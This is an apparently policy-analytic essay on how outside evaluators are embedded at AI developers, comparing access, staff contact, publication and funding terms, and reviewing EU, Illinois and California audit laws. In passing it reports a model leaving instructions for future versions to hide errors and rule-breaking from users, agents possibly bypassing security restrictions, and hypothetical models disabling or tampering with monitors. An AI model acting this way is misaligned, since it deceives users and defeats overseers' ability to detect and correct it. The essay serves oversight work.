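
One person tested part of Anthropic's monitoring, and METR's study of Anthropic's research involved about 15 interviews. A sceptic could reasonably say that reviews this small cover only a small part of a large company, perhaps the part it is most willing to show.

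A single tester who gets past a safeguard has shown that it can fail, even if she has seen little of the company. Showing that a company has no serious faults is much harder. Suppose a reviewer picks 15 teams at random and interviews one person from each, and everyone answers honestly. The reviewer has about a 4% chance of missing a problem that affects one team in five, but about a 74% chance of missing one that affects one team in 50. A small review can therefore detect common problems fairly well but is likely to miss rare ones, and one badly supervised team may be enough to cause an accident.

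Reviewers choose whom to question rather than sampling employees at random, which can help or hurt. They can follow a suspicious answer to the document or employee most likely to explain it, as METR did when it questioned Anthropic's first answer about chain-of-thought training. But they also rely on employees to guide them. In the study of research speed, METR worked most closely with two Anthropic employees whom it considered the best informed at the company on the subject. Their help saved a lot of time, but it also meant that METR learned about part of the company from people whose work it was assessing.

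Charnock and colleagues accept that the first embedded assessments involved too few people, were too short and covered too little. They recommend that evaluators stay continuously, to follow changes and check whether a repair still works months later, and that several organisations take part where one lacks the expertise. This would let outsiders review more, but it would also take up more of the company's staff time and expose more of its secrets. A company can limit both problems by starting with the systems where a failure would do the most damage. Charnock and colleagues suggest starting with the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents may do, and the tests of whether models share their developers' aims.

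## Who decides which outsiders get in, what they see and what they publish?

A larger team of evaluators won't help much if the company chooses which records they read and which employees they meet. Anthropic and OpenAI have so far set the terms of access in a separate agreement with each evaluator. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on 12 September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Both companies had signed agreements by the end of November, but the terms were quite different.

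### The terms at each company

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In the first tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. In the second, they get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators may challenge them in public. In the third, evaluators have similar publication rights and roughly the same access as an employee.

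UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that METR is the only evaluator in the third tier so far. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and is in talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into.

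OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Infobae describes their tasks:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine the rules and safeguards that control them |
| METR | Look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed, and separately test whether its monitoring would catch such behaviour |
| Transluce | Check whether the safety tests that OpenAI runs after training are sufficient and, in 2027, study how the company uses the results to decide on a release |
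| Goodfire | Examine the internal workings of models during training and help staff correct unwanted behaviour |

Apollo's agreement is the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic because more of its terms are public. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes METR's terms in detail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's summary of its terms, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds some of the restrictions.

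| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four agreed claims about whether models subvert their controls |
| Material | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can use | Material relevant to those claims, for agreed models and periods |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and, in most cases, model architecture | Anything it finds technically infeasible or risky to share, or needs to protect as intellectual property |
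| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR like a colleague | OpenAI selects the staff, and Apollo can suggest names |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof for anything it learns from staff |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can dispute them publicly | OpenAI can request removal of confidential evidence, but not just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain the effect |

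The two teams are the same size, but METR can look into whatever seems most worrying at Anthropic, while Apollo has to stick to its four claims.

Charnock and colleagues list seven questions that an agreement of this kind should answer: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what rules govern access and independence, what they publish, and whom they warn about a serious problem. A company can limit what evaluators find through its answer to any of these, or by choosing who the evaluators are and who pays them.

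### Altman's promise

Altman said in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Many safety researchers think the November agreements fall well short of that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use. She asks readers to imagine an employee who has no Slack and may discuss company information only with approved coworkers.

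Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and has given each of them different terms. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which is a reason for some caution about the article's tone, but its account of the restrictions comes mostly from the companies' and assessors' announcements. Mowshowitz, of the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, noticed that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September, without mentioning Altman's earlier and stronger promise.

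OpenAI disputes that the access is shallow. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said the assessors get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which OpenAI chose because they matter most for checking its safety claims. The announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, mentions source code, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers and engineers. A spokesperson also said that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time.

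Both sides can be right about the access. An assessor may see one training run in great depth and still have much less freedom than an employee, who can check other runs or ask a colleague when a question comes up. OpenAI has provided in-depth access, but Altman had also promised that freedom.

The lack of standards is a weaker defence, because Anthropic had none to follow either when it gave METR much broader access a month earlier. OpenAI could reasonably want a cautious first phase, since a mistake with its most sensitive files might be impossible to undo, but then Altman should have promised less. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, and he hopes it will lead to the access Altman described.

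### Choosing the evaluators

Both companies choose their own evaluators, and experts quoted by CNA see this as a threat to independence. In many cases, OpenAI can also approve each member of the team, according to Mother Jones.

A company can influence the results of a risk assessment by picking a weak or friendly evaluator. METR is neither, since it reported in November that Anthropic's public risk report had understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. But a company can also influence the results by choosing among good evaluators, because each one looks for the problems it knows best. A team that has spent years studying scheming will probably recognise a scheming model sooner than anyone else, but it may be much slower to notice that managers are approving releases before the testers have finished.

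An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may also soften its criticism. This would be hard to detect, because it might change only a single word in a summary. A company could reduce the problem by agreeing to a long engagement that it cannot end over an unwelcome finding.

A company has a legitimate reason to approve individual team members, because they will see valuable secrets and one of them may be about to join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest background checks and "cooling-off" periods, during which members may not take certain jobs elsewhere. But a company with an unrestricted right of approval could reject a former employee who knows exactly where to look for problems. It would be safer to limit the right to stated grounds, such as a security risk or a conflict of interest, and to let the evaluator report how many people the company rejected.

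### Setting the question

The four claims in Apollo's assessment are that OpenAI's training did not encourage models to subvert their controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI itself has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions telling future versions to hide errors and rule-breaking from users.

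The answers will depend on which models and periods the agreement covers. Suppose Apollo examines internal use in October and November and finds no attempts at subversion. That finding would hold for those two months even if a model had tried to disable a monitor in September. A reader who saw only "no attempts during internal use" would be misled, so the dates belong in the same sentence as the finding.

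METR has more freedom within a narrow area. Its first assessment at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities, and it can query checkpoints and read the records of training, tests and monitoring. It won't see dangerous behaviour that appears only in a smaller run, though the largest is a sensible place to start because it may well produce the most capable model. METR had published a broader proposal in October for working out the worst things a developer's agents could plausibly do, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than that.

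OpenAI's agreements mainly cover alignment, and METR's second assessment will cover monitoring once the two sides have agreed on its scope. None of the four tasks seems to focus on the permissions of internal agents, although Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments cover them too. This gap is surprising because METR and Redwood Research had found over the summer that OpenAI's Codex agents might be able to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

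### What evaluators can see

Evaluators can answer some questions only with a particular kind of record. For example, a model could do well on a test of whether it resists being switched off because it accepts human control in general, or because the developer trained it on that specific test. In TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research explains that evaluators can distinguish the two only by looking at training data and logs. If the company withholds those files as intellectual property, the evaluators won't know what a good score means.

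Apollo says that an independent evaluation needs the same access as an employee, including to records that a developer might prefer to hide. OpenAI has agreed not to conceal information merely because it is unfavourable. That commitment is hard to enforce, since an unfavourable file may also contain a trade secret, and Apollo can't judge the reason for withholding a file it has never seen. Charnock and colleagues propose that a company give evaluators anything they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain to them. A list of refusals and reasons would at least show whether the refusals mostly concern one subject.

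Access to Slack also matters because evaluators can't request a record unless they know it exists. They may come across an argument in a team's messages that is not in any formal report, such as one about a faulty monitor. If they had to request documents by subject, they would find that argument only by guessing that the monitor was faulty.

The companies have good reasons for some limits. Anthropic fears that details of its model architecture could leak, because evaluators may also work for other developers. According to Clubic, Anthropic generally tries to share such details when enough is at stake, after an internal check. Attackers have also targeted METR, which disclosed that they stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

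Several precautions can reduce this risk without hiding the evidence. During a pilot at OpenAI in July and August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building, and someone accompanied the researchers on site. At Anthropic, the six METR evaluators do not share their work with the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site itself reduces the risk, because a company can supervise material more closely on its premises than after sending it elsewhere.

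Broad access gives outside researchers more material to review, which can take up much of their time. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with reports and test results and have little left for its own tests. Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators place examiners permanently inside large banks. Krell thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, since those banks get whole teams of examiners and have procedures that regulators have studied for decades. He still thinks having the six people is better than having none, and wants Anthropic to add more as its models become more capable.

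### Talking to staff

Employees can tell evaluators things that documents don't record, such as which test everybody on the team distrusts. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. Apollo can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved.

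An approved list can miss important witnesses even if the company draws it up honestly. If 200 employees work in an area, five of them know about a serious fault, and the company picks 20 contacts at random, there is about a 59% chance that none of the five is on the list. A real company wouldn't choose at random. It might include the five because they know the subject best, or leave them out because it considers them difficult. Apollo can suggest names, but only if it has some reason to think of those people.

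Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend because it was slowing down an experiment. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records, but only if that weekend falls within the agreed period. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something remained unconfirmed, but perhaps not that it concerned a monitor. Even if each of these restrictions is reasonable alone, together they could keep an accurate account of a serious failure out of the report.

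One argument for requiring confirmation is that the engineer might be wrong about the reason for the gap, or the assessor might have misunderstood her. A published claim that a company switched off its safeguards could do a lot of damage before anyone corrected it. Careful evaluators would want a second source even without the requirement.

But OpenAI is a poor second source for claims that embarrass it. Asking for an attestation may also expose the person who spoke. If only three people worked on the experiment that weekend, their manager can probably work out who told Apollo. An employee who realises this in advance may decide to say nothing, and the agreement provides no way to record that loss.

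In its proposal of 14 October, METR asks developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would help with this problem. Charnock and colleagues also mention questionnaires, which reach many more people than interviews. Neither fully protects staff, because a detail can identify its source even without a name. Staff who talk to evaluators therefore also need a rule against retaliation that explicitly covers these conversations, including when an employee criticises a decision that broke no rule.

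### What evaluators can publish

Evaluators' rights to publish improved unevenly during 2026. METR studied four companies in February and March and wrote a private report for each. The companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public version. For the July and August pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood wrote a 61-page report for the company but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions.

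The secrecy about redactions was the worst of these restrictions, because a reader who doesn't know something is missing can't allow for it. Under the newer agreements, METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions without revealing what they removed, and Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions. In October Reuters reported that both companies had initially sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

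A right to publish conclusions is less useful without a right to publish the evidence. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a finding if it is confidential, so outsiders may learn what Apollo concluded but be unable to check it. Redactions can be extensive, as they were in METR's study of Anthropic's research speed. METR began that study two months before Anthropic announced its new terms, so it is an imperfect test of them. But any future study of the same subject would need details of training and computing power, which Anthropic considers trade secrets.

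Evaluators in Anthropic's first tier have the weakest position, because they need approval to publish anything. Suppose outsiders complete ten narrow reviews, six reassuring and four worrying. If the company approves all the reassuring reviews and half of the worrying ones, the public sees eight reviews, 75% of them reassuring, when the true share was 60%. There is no sign that Anthropic has blocked a review, and SecureBio published its pilot review of the previous risk report. But readers can't tell an unpublished review from one that never took place. Anthropic could solve this by announcing each review when it begins.

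Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed public report at least every quarter, covering the scope, the findings and evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the company hasn't yet acted on. The company would see each report first and could redact sensitive information on narrow grounds. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction was material to the conclusions. Apollo plans two reports, one on training and the other on tests, internal use and detection. It will include the questions it couldn't assess, which may be among the most useful parts because readers can see from them where a reassuring conclusion doesn't apply.

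### How long they stay and whom they warn

The first investigators of the Hugging Face attack had two days at OpenAI, and the company later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Two days would hardly have been enough to learn how the records were organised, so the investigation's value depended on invitations that OpenAI could have withheld.

Apollo's four months are much better, but if major models appear about every 110 days, as Gomez and colleagues reported, four months cover roughly one new model. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment. Where that isn't yet possible, they would accept regular reviews of flexible length as a temporary measure, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Short reviews can also leave fixes unchecked. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness they found in its production safeguards, but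 the two organisations had not verified this when they published.

Timing also affects what evaluators can find. If the company chooses the date of a visit, managers can postpone a risky experiment until the evaluators have gone. The options that Charnock and colleagues list include unannounced visits and visits at the developer's discretion, at regular intervals or after particular events. A permanent team achieves much the same as unannounced visits, because the company can't postpone its own work indefinitely.

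Publication is too slow for some findings. If an evaluator discovers that a model is tampering with its monitors, the company needs to act that week rather than wait months for a report. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies make a senior employee formally responsible for reviewing findings and overseeing the response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or an oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company would also publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and report on its progress.

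As these assessments mature, they add, a government body should hear about particularly serious concerns that the company has failed to resolve. Telling the government matters because the board may share the executives' reasons for carrying on. But it also gives the company more to lose, and the company may respond by showing evaluators less. Reporting to government would therefore work best where evaluators' access doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

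### Who pays

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic also says that the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Stanciuc (2026) highlights this contradiction in her headline, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic defends the arrangement by saying that the work is urgent and no settled system exists to fund it.

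Accenture's conflict of interest goes beyond the fee, because it also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) presents this as an advantage, because Accenture knows how companies use the technology. That knowledge is valuable, and most of the other evaluators probably have less of it. But if Faculty found that a leading model was unsafe for ordinary office work, this could be awkward for Accenture, its parent company, whose clients were already installing the model. Accenture also plans to work with other AI developers in similar roles, as ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports. More customers would make it less dependent on Anthropic, but they would all be developers with the same interest in a mild report.

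On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what they considered the minimum for independence. They wrote that frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and that no payment should depend on what the evaluator finds. Accenture may fail the condition on other business, unless the joint investment counts as part of the evaluation work and the two companies do little else together. Anthropic itself says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. According to Charnock and colleagues, the AI Evaluator Forum has separately set out minimum conditions for credible embedded assessments.

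METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it uses its own funds for its work at Anthropic. It can afford to because donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* acknowledges that companies have given METR free use of their models and computing credits for its research. The credits are less worrying than a fee because they pay for tests rather than salaries, but an evaluator that couldn't test models without them would still depend on the companies.

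METR refuses fees, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties could matter even without payment, because people are often reluctant to accuse their friends of carelessness. METR has published findings that were awkward for Anthropic, which gives some reassurance. The best remedy is for an organisation with different ties to review the same evidence, which Anthropic could arrange by admitting a second evaluator to its top tier.

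Smaller evaluators have fewer funding options. Apollo Research's *18 Month Update* (2024) reports that the organisation was still looking for long-term donors who would each give millions of dollars, and that its leaders spent much of their time raising money. An evaluator in that position may have to choose between accepting a developer's money and doing less work. If several developers paid into a pooled fund that someone else distributed, an evaluator could criticise one of them without losing its income. It would be hard to decide who should distribute the money, because a committee of developers would again make evaluators' income depend on the companies they assess.

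Goodfire, by contrast, sells a platform for studying the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own research staff. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's help may well make OpenAI's models safer. But because Goodfire will help correct the training runs it examines, it would partly be assessing its own work if it reported favourably on them.

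### Who has no seat

Most of these agreements concern the risk that AI systems escape human control. SecureBio's work on chemical and biological weapons is the main exception, and Faculty's tests might cover more ordinary failures. None of the announced teams represents users or affected people. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned that a handful of organisations should not control oversight. Few organisations are involved now, and one of them, METR, works at both companies.

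This is defensible. Charnock and colleagues focused on developers' internal use of AI because the risks are urgent, the first pilots have shown that outsiders can examine them, and outsiders can't see them any other way. A welfare-rights charity, by contrast, can test a public chatbot on old case files without working inside the company. If only six outsiders can come in, they should probably work on what can't be examined from outside.

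But some evidence about everyday harms is also internal. Only the company can read all its users' complaints, compare them with the tests it ran before release, and check whether a tester had raised the same problem. When OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in 2025, an embedded evaluator could have learned that experienced staff felt uneasy about it. The usual restrictions on access also hinder the study of these harms more than others. Even METR cannot see customer data at Anthropic. This protects people's privacy, but a missing disability exemption would show up in that data.

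Developers could admit other outsiders without giving everyone an employee's access. Something like Anthropic's first tier would suit a charity with one narrow question, such as whether summaries of benefit files leave out facts that change a payment. The company could supply invented or anonymised files and its own error rates, and the charity could bring in claimants and caseworkers to judge the omissions. The charity would need the right to publish without the company's approval, since its main purpose would be to tell welfare offices what it found.

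Transluce's plan for 2027 may come closest among the existing agreements. Transluce intends to study how OpenAI uses its safety test results to decide whether a model is ready for public release. If the study includes tests for everyday harms, Transluce could examine what happens when a model passes the safety thresholds but still fails the people who depend on it.

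## What do laws, standards and company commitments require?

The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI are based on voluntary commitments by the companies. Developers have made similar commitments in their safety frameworks, and a few governments have written rules. As of December 2026, most of the American rules on outside review had not yet taken effect, and the most detailed European one was voluntary.

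### What "as appropriate" permits

Charnock and colleagues quote three companies' frameworks on outside evaluation. Under Anthropic's policy, capability and alignment evaluations will be "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". OpenAI promises to work with third parties on independent evaluations "when available and feasible". Google DeepMind includes "external evaluations" in its risk assessments, also "as appropriate".

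Each company decides what these three phrases mean in a particular case. Suppose a developer releases six models in a year and brings in outsiders for two of them. It can explain that two of the other four closely resembled older models, that the right evaluators were busy for another, and that there was no time for the last. All of this may be true, but the company chose the release date that left no time. None of the phrases sets a minimum number of evaluators or days, or mentions users or affected people.

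Some flexibility over when to involve outside evaluators is sensible, because few organisations can test for severe risks and requiring them to test every small update would waste their time. A company could keep that flexibility and still record, for each model, whether outsiders took part and, if not, why. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. It doesn't require them to explain why they left evaluators out.

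### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society. It doesn't require outside evaluators. One of its recitals (introductory paragraphs that guide how courts read a law but create no duties) mentions internal or independent testing "as appropriate".

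The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has the firmer wording. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU AI Act. A company can refuse to sign, as Meta did, and show another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, signatories "will ensure" that qualified independent evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, test a model for systemic risks. These tests are part of the full risk assessment that a company must finish before it puts the model on the market. Evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and adequate security, and they can't depend on the developer for money, operations or management. The company has to give them adequate access and time. The Code treats at least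 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, five times what SecureBio got for GPT-6 Astra. The shorter period doesn't prove a breach, because the 20-day figure is only an example and other evaluators may have had longer, but outsiders can use the figure as a benchmark.

The duty has two exceptions. One covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must know of no other change that would materially increase the risk. This will rarely exempt a flagship model, since companies build those to score higher. It could exempt a smaller model that no outsider has examined, because the reference can be a model that was on sale before the Code appeared. The exception also depends on the company recognising risky changes, and OpenAI released its GPT-4o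 update without recognising that it was sycophantic.

The other exception applies if the company can't find anyone suitable despite an early search, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A 20-day call followed by a 20-day evaluation takes eight weeks, about half the usual time between major models, so companies have to start looking while a model is still in training. They could also unintentionally make the search fail by setting confidentiality terms that a careful evaluator won't sign.

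The EU's AI Office checks all this. Each company sends it a report on the model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report has to include any available reports by the outside evaluators and explain why the company chose them. If it used none, the company must show that one of the exceptions applied. But the report is due only by the day of release, so the AI Office has no guaranteed time to object before customers start using the model. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* reports that an early draft went further by naming the AI Office itself as a possible tester before deployment.

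After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Evaluators in Anthropic's first tier have no such protection.

### Who helps to list the risks in Europe

Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's Code calls for outsiders to test for risks already identified. The Code is much less demanding about who helps to identify those risks.

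Companies must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also draw up a wider list of risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples to consider include public mental health, privacy, discrimination and the environment, so the list could be far broader than most companies' own frameworks.

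The Code lists eight methods as examples of how a company can gather information. They include web searches, interviews with experts, and "lay interviews, surveys, community consultations, or other participatory research methods", which can cover research on vulnerable groups. The methods are joined by "and/or", so a company could review the literature and interview experts without using any participatory methods. "Frequent dialogues with affected stakeholders" after release are also optional, because the Code gives them as one of 11 examples of how to monitor a model. Companies must also describe whether input from outsiders such as governments affects their decision to go ahead, but they may answer that it doesn't.

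Even a company that held the consultations might not hear that its model had left a disability exemption out of a summary. Under the Code, a systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market. Older and weaker models also leave things out of summaries, so the company could reasonably decide that the problem falls outside the Code.

### Duties on the welfare office

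Other parts of EU law deal with such harms, but mostly place the duty on the organisation that uses the system. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, public bodies must assess how certain high-risk systems will affect fundamental rights before first using them. They must list the groups of people likely to be affected, the harms those people could suffer, how humans will oversee the system and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then send the result to a national regulator.

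A welfare office in the EU would have to do this for a system that decides who qualifies for benefits. A chatbot that only summarises files may not count, because the Act exempts some systems that prepare material for a human decision. The office could argue that a caseworker still decides, but claimants could reply that a caseworker with thirty files to go reads only the summary, so the summary strongly influences the decision.

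If the duty applies, the office must name the claimants as an affected group but needn't speak to any of them. A recital suggests that the office "could" involve their representatives, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. The EU has also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and the first are now due to apply in December 2027, according to The National Law Review (July 2026).

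The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* (Kaminski and Malgieri, 2025) cites it as a law that requires consultation with affected people. Before handling personal data in a way that is likely to be high-risk, an organisation must assess the impact and seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. But this duty to consult, too, applies only "where appropriate", and the organisation can set it aside to protect commercial interests or security. Official guidance advises organisations to write down their reasons if they decide not to consult.

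### What happened with online platforms

The Digital Services Act gives an idea of how such rules work in practice, because it has applied to the largest online platforms and search engines for several years. Each year they must assess the systemic risks of their services in the EU and pay for an independent audit of their compliance. A recital of the Act recommends involving users, groups their services might affect, independent experts and civil society, again where appropriate.

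The companies published their first assessments and audits in late 2024. A coalition of civil society groups that read them complained of little sign of meaningful consultation. Campaigners who hoped to be consulted have an interest in saying so, and some consultation may have gone unreported. Still, the companies commissioned the audits they were required to, while outsiders can't easily tell whether they held the consultations that were only recommended.

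### Illinois and other American rules

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the requirement into law as SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026). The Senate had passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. From January 2028, they must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and to check its safeguards. This requirement only covers describing an approach, so a developer that wrote that it uses third parties "when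 available and feasible" would probably satisfy it.

Each year the developer must hire a third party to audit whether it has complied with the law's rules on frameworks, including whether it followed its own framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, but the developer can pay the auditor as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Auditors can see everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer may require them to read material on its premises and restrict their notes.

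Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify the redactions. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If they ask for access to the report, the company can still redact it, so the state can know less than the company's hired auditor. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, normally receives a company's report in full.

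During the debate, Senator John Curran objected that nothing in the bill would prevent his next-door neighbour from serving as an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Amendments then required auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Curran became one of the bill's sponsors. TechNet, a technology industry group, still complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. This criticism is fair, because the law refers to generally accepted auditing standards, which are well established for company accounts but much less so for AI safety. Anthropic, which will have to undergo these audits, was among those who helped to shape them by proposing changes to the bill.

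"Neither California nor New York requires independent audits", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The other main duties in the three states are similar, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois largely copied them from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, as does most of the Illinois law, except the framework and audit requirements. Illinois also does more for staff who see a problem. Large developers must let them report it anonymously inside the company, update them every month and give directors a summary every quarter.

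The main federal measure is the White House Accord of September 2026, which is voluntary and not enforceable in court. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The Great American AI Act, a federal bill that would use licensed verifiers, was still a discussion draft in July, according to DLA Piper. If Congress passes a law with equivalent duties, including independent audits, Illinois can let developers follow that law instead of its own.

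### Auditing compliance and assessing risk

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring proof that their processes operate as intended. This is an improvement, but a process that operates as intended can still miss dangers.

Anthropic's survey of 16 employees shows the difference. If the company's framework had promised such a survey, a compliance auditor would have found that Anthropic kept its promise, because it sent out the survey, collected the answers and followed up the worrying ones. METR objected that the answer options couldn't support a claim of very low risk, but an auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had followed its own rules would have had no reason to raise that objection.

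A developer can also break the law without endangering anyone, for example by publishing a change to its framework on day 31 instead of within the 30 days that Illinois allows.

Compliance audits are also weaker when the promises they check are vague. A company that gave outside evaluators four days would fail if it had promised 20, but could argue that it had complied if it had promised only "appropriate" time. This is a problem for a law that relies on frameworks developers write themselves, because it gives them a legal reason to write vaguely. Illinois limits this a little by requiring developers to publish a justification for any material change to their frameworks. The European Code handles the problem better. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so an outsider can at least argue about whether four days meets that definition.

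Illinois auditors may be able to look beyond compliance. They must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have any real power. The law is also slightly inconsistent about the scope of the audit. The main section requires an audit of compliance, but the section on federal equivalents refers to audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks", which sounds broader, so the first auditors will have to decide how much to examine.

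California's SB 813 became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). It establishes independent verification organisations, which are auditors that the state recognises for their expertise. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill distinguishes audits that check whether a system complies with state law from audits that assess it against an "advanced safety standard". The second kind can come closer to measuring the actual danger, but it will still miss a risk that nobody thought of when the standard was written.

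According to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, the bill aims to support an ecosystem of independent evaluators. California is in effect organising a supply of the auditors that Illinois will create demand for in 2028. A developer looking for an auditor for Illinois could reasonably start with those California has recognised. AB 1405, a separate Californian bill introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state, which would also have helped with Curran's worry about his neighbour.

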